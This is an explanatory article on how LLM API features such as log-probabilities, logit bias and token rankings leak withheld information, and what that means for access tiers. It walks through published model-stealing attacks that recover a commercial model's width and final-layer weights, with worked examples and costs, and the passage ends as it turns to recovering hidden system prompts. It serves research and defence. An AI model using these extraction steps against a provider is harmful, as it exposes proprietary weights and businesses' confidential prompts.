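# Information leakage between parts of an AI model, and what it means for access tiers

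## Model parts, interfaces and access tiers

A large language model is a program that continues text. The company that built it usually runs it on its own servers, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get results back. The company decides what the results contain. Some services return only text. Others also return word probabilities or convert documents into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, and some let customers retrain the model on their own examples. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, normally stay on the company's servers, as do details of its design, its standing instructions and its training data.

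A developer can release some parts of an AI model and withhold others, but the model's outputs depend on all of them together. For example, a probability returned by an API depends on both the withheld weights and the hidden instructions, so a user who collects enough probabilities can sometimes infer one or the other. An interface is any defined way of interacting with the model, and leakage is the recovery, through a permitted interface, of information that the developer meant to withhold about a part of the model or its input. Leakage complicates the design of access tiers, which are sets of permissions that a developer grants together to a class of users, such as the public, vetted researchers or auditors. If one permission in a tier reveals information that the developer meant to exclude from it, the tier grants more access than its list of permissions shows.

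### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each position in a text can draw on the positions before it. When a user types "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A short common word is usually one token, while longer words break into several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector called the input embedding.

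The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and the length of that vector is the model's hidden dimension, or width. "Activations" is the broader term for all the intermediate values the network computes. By the last layer, the hidden state at the word "is" has to hold whatever the model will use to choose the next token.

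A final weight matrix *W*, the output projection, turns this hidden state *h* into the logits *z* = *Wh*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is typically much larger than the hidden dimension, so a fairly short vector determines a very long list of logits.

A function called the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 the first token's probability rises to about 0.87, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

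Log-probabilities, the logarithms of these values, carry almost the same information as the logits. At a temperature of 1, each log-probability equals its logit minus log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), a constant shared by every token at that position. In the toy example, the constant is about 2.41 and the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same log-probabilities. A user who sees log-probabilities can therefore work out every difference between logits, but not the logits themselves.

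Interfaces give access to this path at different points. Ordinary text sampling returns only the token produced at the end. A log-probability interface shows the distribution one step earlier. Logit bias lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. For example, adding 1 to the logit of the second token above makes it as probable as the first, at about 0.47 each. Activation reading shows values computed in the middle of the network. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples that the user supplies. It relies on gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Some research interfaces would let users see gradients as well.

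The word "embedding" has more than one meaning. The input embedding is a vector for one token at the start of the path through the model. A commercial embedding service returns a vector for a whole text, which is meant for search and comparison and often comes from a different model.

Developers commonly withhold the weights, the architecture (the number, kind and size of the layers) and the training data, which affects the model's output only through the weights. Bucknall and Trager note that OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving GPT-4's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method out of its technical report. The system prompt and the reasoning record are also often hidden, although both consist of ordinary tokens. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's text. The model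 processes the two together, so the system prompt can influence every logit that follows. The reasoning record is the text that a model generates before its answer, and many providers hide it, summarise it or return it only in encrypted form.

### What commercial APIs have exposed

Bucknall and Trager catalogued the public APIs of three large developers as of 10 August 2023. Their catalogue is a historical baseline for the features that matter most to leakage, not a guide to what those companies offer in late 2026.

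| Feature, August 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Up to five most likely next tokens | No | No |
| Logit bias | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Text embeddings | Yes, as a separate feature | Not listed | Yes, from a separate model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base GPT-3 models only | Not as standard; customers could register interest | No |
| Weights, activations, gradients | No | No | No |

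Entries like these go out of date quickly. By January 2024 OpenAI's fine-tuning service already covered GPT-3.5, a newer model than any in the fine-tuning row. The catalogue also has no row for reasoning records. A little over a year later, releasing a model's internal chains of thought had become a separate access decision, and *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) listed it among the disclosures that might make powerful models easier to misuse.

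### Ways of describing access

Software testers and security engineers have long sorted access by how much of a system the tester can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) applied those categories to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A user with black-box access can design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities, and the extent of that view varies. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues added de facto white-box access, in which the user can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They also defined a separate class, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation,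 code and training data.

These labels fit commercial products only loosely. OpenAI's 2023 service returned log-probabilities to paying customers, which makes it grey-box under the definition above. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for the de facto white-box level and higher, yet their example of running an algorithm on hidden parameters through an API is OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Authors also define the labels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues would count both as outside-the-box.

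A list of permissions avoids some of this trouble. Bucknall and Trager's list for transformer language models has 19 forms of access in five categories.

| Category | What the user may do |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Obtain text automatically; see logits or probabilities; choose and adjust the sampling method |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on examples, with a custom measure of error, or by reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal) |
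| Inspecting | View parameters, activations and attention, gradients, or hidden states; run calculations on them |
| Modifying | Change parameters, activations or hidden states; insert calculations that alter them as the model runs |
| Information about the model | Examine training data; use snapshots from different stages of training; compare related models; learn the architecture and training procedure |

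Bucknall and Trager coded 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what outside researchers need. Only 6 papers studied models solely through an API. In 32, the researchers or their organisation had built the model, and 22 used models that anyone could download. Interpretability work, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, required the deepest access, while most behavioural evaluation needed little more than sampling.

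In principle, the categories can be separated finely. A researcher can set an activation to zero and watch the effect without learning its original value, so permission to modify does not require permission to inspect. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a feature in the activations, while the activation values stay on the developer's server. But the interviewees disagreed about how much protection this gives. One thought that some experiments could map which components matter without exposing any of the underlying numbers. Another, asked the same question, said that any such arrangement would reveal a good deal about the architecture, including how many components the model has and how large they are, which would be leakage from one row of the table into another.

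### Structured access

The policy idea behind most of these arrangements is structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which a developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The paper distinguishes use controls, which aim to stop harmful use, from modification and reproduction controls, which aim to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. For example, a developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses can vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it that way, which is a use control. Keeping the weights secret is a modification and reproduction control. So is a quota on queries, because a user with unlimited queries could train a rival model on the answers.

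Shevlane argues for hosting models in the cloud because software is both information and a tool. People can read, copy and share a file of weights, and with suitable hardware they can also run it. Releasing only part of the information is a poor way to control use. For example, Microsoft researchers published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction. Shevlane instead proposes letting people use a model without giving them the underlying information, so that the host can allow some uses and block others.

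The keycard comparison holds only if using the tool doesn't reveal enough information to rebuild it. Shevlane recognized that it might, and discussed users who train new models on an existing model's outputs. Shevlane also asked how deep an outside interpretability analysis could go before it revealed too much that would help someone recreate the model, but left open whether researchers could study individual neurons or only the activity of whole layers.

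### How the question arose

Bucknall and Trager wrote that a thief does not necessarily need access to a model's weights, because someone with comprehensive access to its activations can infer the weights approximately and without significant difficulty. They offered no experiment or citation for this claim, but it bears on their recommendations. Their proposed research API would let trusted researchers see logits and fine-tune the model, but not inspect or modify its internals, partly because internals are so sensitive.

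Casper and colleagues made a related point about auditors, arguing that forbidding a developer to share weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do the developer little harm, but sharing some values that are not weights might do a great deal. The paper's example is the product of a weight and the activation that feeds into it. An auditor who reads an activation of 3 and a product of 1.5 can work out that the weight is 0.5. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers need a way to object to particular requests, with someone to adjudicate, and that designing an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

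In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) asked how forms of access between black-box and white-box affect the risk that someone steals or duplicates a model. They wanted to measure how much risk each intermediate permission adds to the risk already present with black-box access. A user with only text outputs can train an imitation and use it to develop attacks that also work on the original. For example, researchers had shown that access to output logits, an intermediate permission, is enough to reveal a model's hidden dimension, although Reuel and colleagues thought it unclear how far this was a practical threat.

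That case spans two categories in Bucknall and Trager's table. Seeing logits is a form of sampling, while the hidden dimension is part of the architecture, which the table lists under information about the model. A developer who let users see logits but withheld the hidden dimension would protect very little, because the logits can reveal it.

Kembery and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that access styles are not necessarily distinct, since users may be able to extract information about one component by accessing another. "Access style" is their term for permission to use some aspect of a model in a particular way. They made the remark in passing and cited only one work, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a production language model. It was part of a broader criticism of the concepts available to decision-makers. They wrote that replacing "open versus closed" with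 a spectrum had helped, but that a spectrum suggests risks and uses grow steadily along it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a view close to the one they criticised, that stronger forms of access bring an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system, leaving resources aside.

The two views are more compatible than they look. Giving someone another permission never reduces what they can work out, so a set of permissions reveals at least as much as any subset of it. Two sets are harder to rank when neither contains the other, for example log-probabilities without fine-tuning and fine-tuning without log-probabilities. No single scale from black-box to white-box access settles which of those reveals more, and the answer may depend on what the developer is trying to protect.

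### What can leak, and how completely

Developers have at least four things to protect. The first is the model's parameters and architecture. Even a single fact about architecture can matter commercially. Bucknall and Trager point out that competitors can aim to match a model's size once they know it. Another is the model's inputs, which may belong to someone other than the developer. They include a business's system prompt, another customer's messages, and the documents behind a database of stored embeddings.

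Training data can leak even from text outputs. Reuel and colleagues cite experiments that extracted large amounts of it word for word, some with black-box access and some with white-box access. Removing duplicates from the data before training reduces this leakage, though one study they cite found only a marginal improvement.

Finally, capabilities can leak even if none of the other three do. In distillation, someone trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The new model may have a different architecture and share no weights with the old one. Bucknall and Trager already considered this form of imitation cheap in 2023. It requires only permission to sample from the model, so keeping the weights completely secret would not prevent it.

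There are also different levels of recovery, and reports of successful attacks are easy to misread when they omit the level. Exact recovery means obtaining the withheld information itself, such as the word-for-word text of a system prompt or the integer value of the hidden dimension.

Some secrets can be recovered only up to a symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the layer computes. A layer with three neurons has six such orderings, and nobody can tell from its inputs and outputs which one the developer stored. The output projection also has a symmetry, and a larger one. If *W* is the projection matrix and *h* is its input, then *Wh* = (*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) for any invertible matrix *A*, so a user who sees only logits cannot tell *W* from *WA*⁻¹. A thief who recovers the whole model up to such a symmetry loses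 nothing, because the copy behaves identically. But someone who recovers only one layer and wants to join it to a layer obtained elsewhere needs both to use the same *A*.

Statistical recovery is looser still. The attacker gets something that measurably resembles the secret, such as a distilled model that agrees with the original on most prompts, or a reconstructed document with the right subject but the wrong names. This grade also includes membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Scores at this grade mean little without a comparison, because if half the test texts were in the training data, guessing without access to the model would be right about half the time.

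A safeguard may work against one grade of recovery but not another. A filter that blocks verbatim passages of training data prevents exact recovery through the model's outputs, but Reuel and colleagues note that a model can still produce the same information in slightly different words.

A user's inferable set is everything the user can recover from their permissions within a stated limit on queries, money or computing time. It includes information that only a combination of permissions reveals. The simplest such combination is log-probabilities and logit bias. A list of the five most likely tokens shows five log-probabilities at each position. If the list reflects the bias, a user can raise other tokens into it a few at a time and read their values too.

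## From output probabilities to the final layer's weights

Log-probabilities and logit bias are ordinary features for developers who build on a language model. Log-probabilities show how likely an answer is under the model, and logit bias can keep unwanted words out of the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer with both features could work out a commercial model's width and then recover its output projection, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Their attack starts from the output layer, where the calculation is linear. Earlier attempts to reconstruct a neural network exactly from its outputs started from the input layer and had succeeded only with small networks of a simple design.

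### Why logits reveal the width

Suppose an API returned the complete logit vector for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that did, but this case is the easiest to analyse, and a user can often reconstruct the logits that an API doesn't return.

The logits are *z* = *Wh*, where *h* is the hidden state and *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each of its logit vectors has 32,000 entries, but is a sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*, each multiplied by an entry of *h*. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace, however many prompts the user tries. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

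A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the effect. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and three prompts produce the following values.

| Prompt | Hidden state (withheld) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |

The user sees only the last column. The logits for prompts A and B are not multiples of each other, but those for C equal 0.6 times those for A minus 0.2 times those for B, so the three vectors contain only two independent directions. Further prompts would not add a third, so the user can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing *W* or any hidden state.

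To state this in general, let *d* be the width, and place the logit vectors from *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Carlini and colleagues' lemma has two parts:

- The rank of *Q* is never more than *d*.
- It equals *d* if *W* and *H* both have rank *d*.

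The second part requires at least *d* prompts, varied enough for their hidden states to span all *d* dimensions. It also requires that no column of *W* be a weighted sum of the others, which is very likely true in a trained model.

Computers round the values they store, so real logit vectors never satisfy such relations exactly. The user instead calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the collected vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. In the toy example, the singular values are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a small positive number, but the drop after the second value would still be obvious. Carlini and colleagues estimated the width by counting the singular values before the largest proportional drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model 2,048 dimensions wide, no drop appeared until they had collected more than 2,048 logit vectors.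 After that, extra vectors did not increase the number of large singular values.

The user doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, because the logits of any fixed set of slightly more than *d* tokens almost always have the same rank. The method also works with log-probabilities, which differ from logits by a constant within each vector. Subtracting each vector's average removes that constant, and the three toy vectors still satisfy the same relation afterward.

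Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models whose weights they could inspect. The last column below compares each recovered matrix with the real one, after the change of coordinates that best aligns the two.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
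| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻², roughly 30 to 700 times larger than these errors. The recovered widths are within one dimension of the true width for every model except GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 instead of 768. The difference comes from the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions at its default numerical precision. When Carlini and colleagues ran it at higher precision, all 768 appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. The method therefore measures the number of dimensions a model uses at the service's precision, which is usually but not always the number in its design.

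The same data can also reveal whether a transformer uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common formulas for normalising the hidden state just before the output projection. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension, but a constant vector added afterwards usually hides the loss. Subtracting the average logit vector across prompts cancels that constant, so the measured width falls by one with LayerNorm but not with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this difference on open models and then saw the drop in two commercial models, OpenAI's ada and babbage.

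### Why the matrix comes back in unknown coordinates

The logit vectors also contain information about *W*, combined with the hidden states. In the toy example, writing the logits for prompts A and B side by side gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which equals *W* times a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. The user cannot separate these two factors because of the symmetry of the output projection. A different model could have this product as its *W*, with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.2) as its hidden states for the three prompts, and produce identical logits.

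With real models, the user applies a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that averages out some of the rounding error, and obtains *WG* for some unknown *d* × *d* matrix *G*. Carlini and colleagues proved that further queries can never determine *W* exactly. Given any transformer of the usual kind, they could construct another with a different output projection but the same output for every prompt. They rotated the hidden state throughout the network and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it so that the rotations cancelled. Someone who can also read the hidden states can solve for *G*, but reading them requires a separate permission.

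Normalisation narrows the possibilities because it forces hidden states onto a sphere before the final scaling, and a general change of coordinates would distort that sphere. Once the scaling weights are treated as part of *W*, only rotations and reflections remain, which leaves roughly *d*²/2 unknown numbers instead of *d*². Carlini and colleagues recovered *W* up to a rotation or reflection on the tiny Pythia-14M, but the computing time grows up to the sixth power of the width, and they judged the method impractical for large commercial models. They also suggested that rounded weights might one day help narrow the possibilities further. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so perhaps only one of the matrices *WG* has entries that all fall on the permitted values. Finding it is computationally hard in general, although particular cases could be easier.

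### How two permitted features restore the logits

Suppose that an API lists only the most likely tokens, that *R* is the top one, and that the user adds a bias *B* large enough to bring an unlikely token *i* into the list. The API then returns two log-probabilities:

*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *B* − *L*

*y*_R = *z*_R − *L*

Here *L* is the constant that all log-probabilities at a position share, recalculated with the bias included. The user doesn't know it, but subtraction removes it:

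*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

The user can see or has chosen every term on the right. For prompt A in the toy model, the logits are (1, 2, 3, 0). If the API lists two tokens, it normally shows the third and second. With a bias of 10 on the fourth token, it returns log probabilities of about −0.001 for that token and −7.001 for the third. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias gives −3, which is the fourth token's original logit minus the third's. A second query finds the first token's logit relative to the third in the same way. The user ends up with (−2, −1, 0, −3), which is the original vector with 3 subtracted from every entry and is enough for the rank argument.

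A list of five log-probabilities can include the reference token and four others, so each query yields four new logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full logit vector takes 25,000 queries. At the time, OpenAI let users bias up to 300 tokens at once by as much as 100 in either direction, which was more than the method needed.

More restricted versions of the two features also leak information. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only one bias value, −1. A user can't raise an unlikely token to the top with this bias, but lowering one token's probability slightly raises all the others. In the toy example, biasing the fourth token by −1 raises the top token's log-probability from −0.440 to −0.420, and from this change the user can calculate that the fourth token's probability was 0.032.

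An API that lets users set logit bias leaks information about the logits even if it returns no log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the model produces the token with the largest logit, so a user can raise the bias on another token until the model produces that one instead. The bias at which the output switches equals the gap between the two logits. In simulations, Carlini and colleagues compared several methods of recovering logits by their precision and the number of queries they needed.

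| What the API returns | Limits on bias | Precision of recovered logits | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | Wide range | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| One log-probability | 0 or −1 only | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| The chosen token, searched one token at a time | Wide range | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
| The chosen token, searched many tokens at a time | Wide range | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

Under simplifying assumptions, the last method needs at most twice as many queries as the best possible method, since the name of a single token carries limited information. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't prevent someone from recovering the logits, but each one takes about 15 times as many queries as it would with the best method that uses log-probabilities.

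### What the method recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues advance permission to test five models that it offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
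| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, but allowed them to publish the other three because it had already deprecated those models. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the full output projections of ada and babbage, for $16 in total, with typical errors below 7 × 10⁻⁴ after the best change of coordinates. They did not attempt this for the remaining three models, in order to protect the weights, so the costs given for those matrices are estimates based on each model's size. They later deleted the data.

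Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made the same rank argument in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from its 0125 version. OpenAI's service gave slightly different answers to repeated queries, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They used the gap between the top two log-probabilities to identify which copy had answered, so they could assemble each distribution from the same copy's answers.

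The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank. They added that models of that width usually have about 7 billion parameters, though a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token could have many more. This is a much weaker result than the widths OpenAI confirmed, because they measured only an upper limit and relied on design conventions for the width and parameter count.

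### What the providers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google modified their APIs to prevent the method or make it more expensive. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Users kept both features but could no longer use logit bias to get log-probabilities that the API would not otherwise return. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for the words of their own prompt. Those log-probabilities would have made the method even cheaper.

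The slower search through logit bias still worked in principle, so the remaining defence was its cost. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this cost was less of a barrier than it seemed. Once someone has collected *d* independent full outputs, every later output is a weighted sum of them, so a user can measure only *d* of its entries and calculate the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with log-probabilities available, this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from 25,000 to about 800. One person can pay for the initial collection and share it with everyone else.

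Access has since narrowed. In autumn 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still allowed access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through improvised workarounds. The most common objection to removing these features is that people use them. For example, researchers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let users ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their probabilities. They expected this to stop the recovery of the final layer.

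A block-list also leaks information, although less. A user can record the model's top token, ban it, record the next one, and continue down the vocabulary. This gives a complete ranking of the tokens but no probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) pointed out this method in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* and studied what such rankings reveal.

Rankings contain information about *W* because the bottleneck makes most of them impossible. In the toy model, the fourth logit equals twice the first minus the second. Whenever the first token outranks the second, the fourth must outrank the first, so the order 1, 2, 3, 4 cannot occur. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues used this information by treating each token's position in the ranking as if it were a logit and applying the same decomposition as before. The singular values of Pythia-70M's rankings dropped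 sharply after 512, the model's true width, and the recovered matrix resembled *W* more closely as they added samples.

The proof of recovery covers only idealised models. It assumes that hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across contexts. Real models fit the first assumption roughly and the second well. The experiment used tens of thousands of complete rankings from a very small model. Getting even one such ranking from a block-list would take a query for nearly every token in the vocabulary, so the leak remains theoretical for a large commercial model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that short lists prevent recovery. For Pythia-70M, lists had to be many thousands of tokens long before the recovered matrix was closer to the true one than was the matrix of a sibling model trained on slightly different data.

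### Detecting updates and identifying models

Each model's logits occupy a subspace specific to that model, so outsiders can use it to check which model a provider is serving. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M and compared it with the subspaces of neighbouring checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only the subspace of the checkpoint that had produced it. The test doesn't require access to the prompt, because changing the prompt changes the hidden state but not *W*.

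For the same reason, Finlayson and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper, customers could distinguish between kinds of unannounced update. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained some layers without changing the output projection. A new subspace indicates full retraining. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, falls between the two. It adds a simple correction to a weight matrix, so it should shift the subspace in a correspondingly simple way, but Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for that to future work.

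The subspace could also expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own in breach of the licence, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model. A match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one doesn't rule copying out, because a company can avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Such a signature is weak proof in a dispute because anyone who has recovered the subspace can forge it by inventing probabilities that lie there. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a stricter signature based on the normalisation step. Normalisation places hidden states on a sphere, and the last layer stretches and rotates that sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within the subspace. In tests on four open models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss), each model's outputs were closest to its own ellipsoid by several orders of magnitude,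 even after the researchers had moved them into the other models' subspaces. The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

Recovering an ellipsoid takes far more data than recovering a subspace, since the number of outputs required grows with the square of the width and the number of queries grows faster than its cube. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The second figure is based on a width of 4,650, the upper limit from the 2024 measurement, and would be lower if the width is 4,096. For a model as large as Llama 3 70B at gpt-4-turbo prices, the estimate exceeds $16 million. Computing the ellipsoid from the outputs is harder still. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipsoid of a model 64 dimensions wide, but they extrapolated from timings in up to 256 dimensions that a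 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They advised caution about that extrapolation, and they could not rule out a quicker way to forge outputs without recovering the ellipsoid.

They proposed that a provider give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether the model had produced a harmful output. The third party would not need the prompt or any other weights. But the provider would have to keep supplying log-probabilities, which most providers have stopped doing. The ranking signature of 2026 does not require them. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues proved that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. For Pythia-70M, a list of the top 512 tokens was long enough to distinguish the model from its sibling but too short to reveal the final layer. However, a provider that limited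 the list to exactly the model's width would reveal that width.

### Structure beyond the next token

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, 2025) asked whether whole continuations have a similar structure. They built a larger table with one row for each opening text and columns for the logits that follow each of many continuations. The width of the final layer does not limit the rank of this table, because each continuation passes through the whole network and changes the hidden state.

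The table was nevertheless close to low rank in a range of open models. Its singular values declined smoothly instead of dropping at one point. For OLMo-7B, the *i*th value was roughly proportional to 1/*i*^0.54. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the table to a given accuracy, however large the table grows. An untrained version of OLMo-1B had an exponent of about 0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

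One consequence is that a model's answers to some prompts partly determine its answers to others. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated texts, including random strings of tokens, and then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for those texts. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were, and they clearly reflected the target prompt. If this worked against a commercial service, a filter that inspects prompts would receive nothing related to the target prompt. But to calculate the weights for the combination, Golowich and colleagues first had to query the model on the target prompt. They expected that another model could supply these weights instead, but did not test this.

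In December 2025, the same researchers published *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), which gives an algorithm proven to learn to imitate any model with this structure from its logits. The number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm recovers the model's behaviour, not its weights, so it is closer to distillation than to recovering *W*. It is also not yet practical. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank, but in OLMo2-1B the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on the 8-million-parameter TinyStories-8M, produced readable but odd sentences, including one in which an upset baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

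### How much the final layer matters

The output projection is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, about 131 million, or 2 percent of the model's parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version it is about 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layer before it. The rank argument depends on the last step being linear, and the earlier layers are nonlinear.

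The proportion is higher in models, such as GPT-2, that use one matrix both to look up input tokens and to produce logits. Recovering the output projection of such a model also reveals its first layer, in the same unknown coordinates. In GPT-2 Small, the shared matrix holds about 39 million of the 124 million parameters, nearly a third. Recovering this matrix does not reveal any of the attention or feed-forward weights between the first and final layers.

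In a 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues concluded that this leakage benefits customers more than it harms providers. They argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor improve its own model, and that cheaper access to full outputs only makes existing threats more efficient. They saw no need for providers to change their APIs. Carlini and colleagues agreed that learning the layer appears to have "no immediate practical consequences", but they were more concerned by the precedent, since nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer. They left open whether such methods add to the danger already posed by distillation.

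Later evidence mostly supports the modest view of the weights themselves. Researchers have found subtler ways to reach the final layer and new uses for its geometry, but none of the studies described here recovers a deeper layer of a large model. The precedent still matters for access decisions because the providers had offered ordinary customers the combination that leaked the weights, apparently without realising what it revealed. OpenAI evidently considered the width of a current model worth protecting, since it asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold that number and changed its API.

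A user who has recovered the matrix *WG* can also take the logits from any new prompt and solve for *G*⁻¹*h*, the final hidden state in the unknown coordinates. In the toy example, prompt C gives (0.6, −0.2) instead of (0, 1). No information is lost, because the change of coordinates is reversible and the same for every prompt. Someone who buys access only to log-probabilities and logit bias may therefore obtain a vector that the model computed from the entire prompt, including any part the provider kept hidden.

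## From output probabilities to hidden prompts and internal states

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model may regard the chatbot's system prompt as a trade secret. Researchers have trained models to recover hidden prompts from output probabilities, and found that the probabilities also contain image details unrelated to the question asked.

### Why the probabilities depend on the whole prompt

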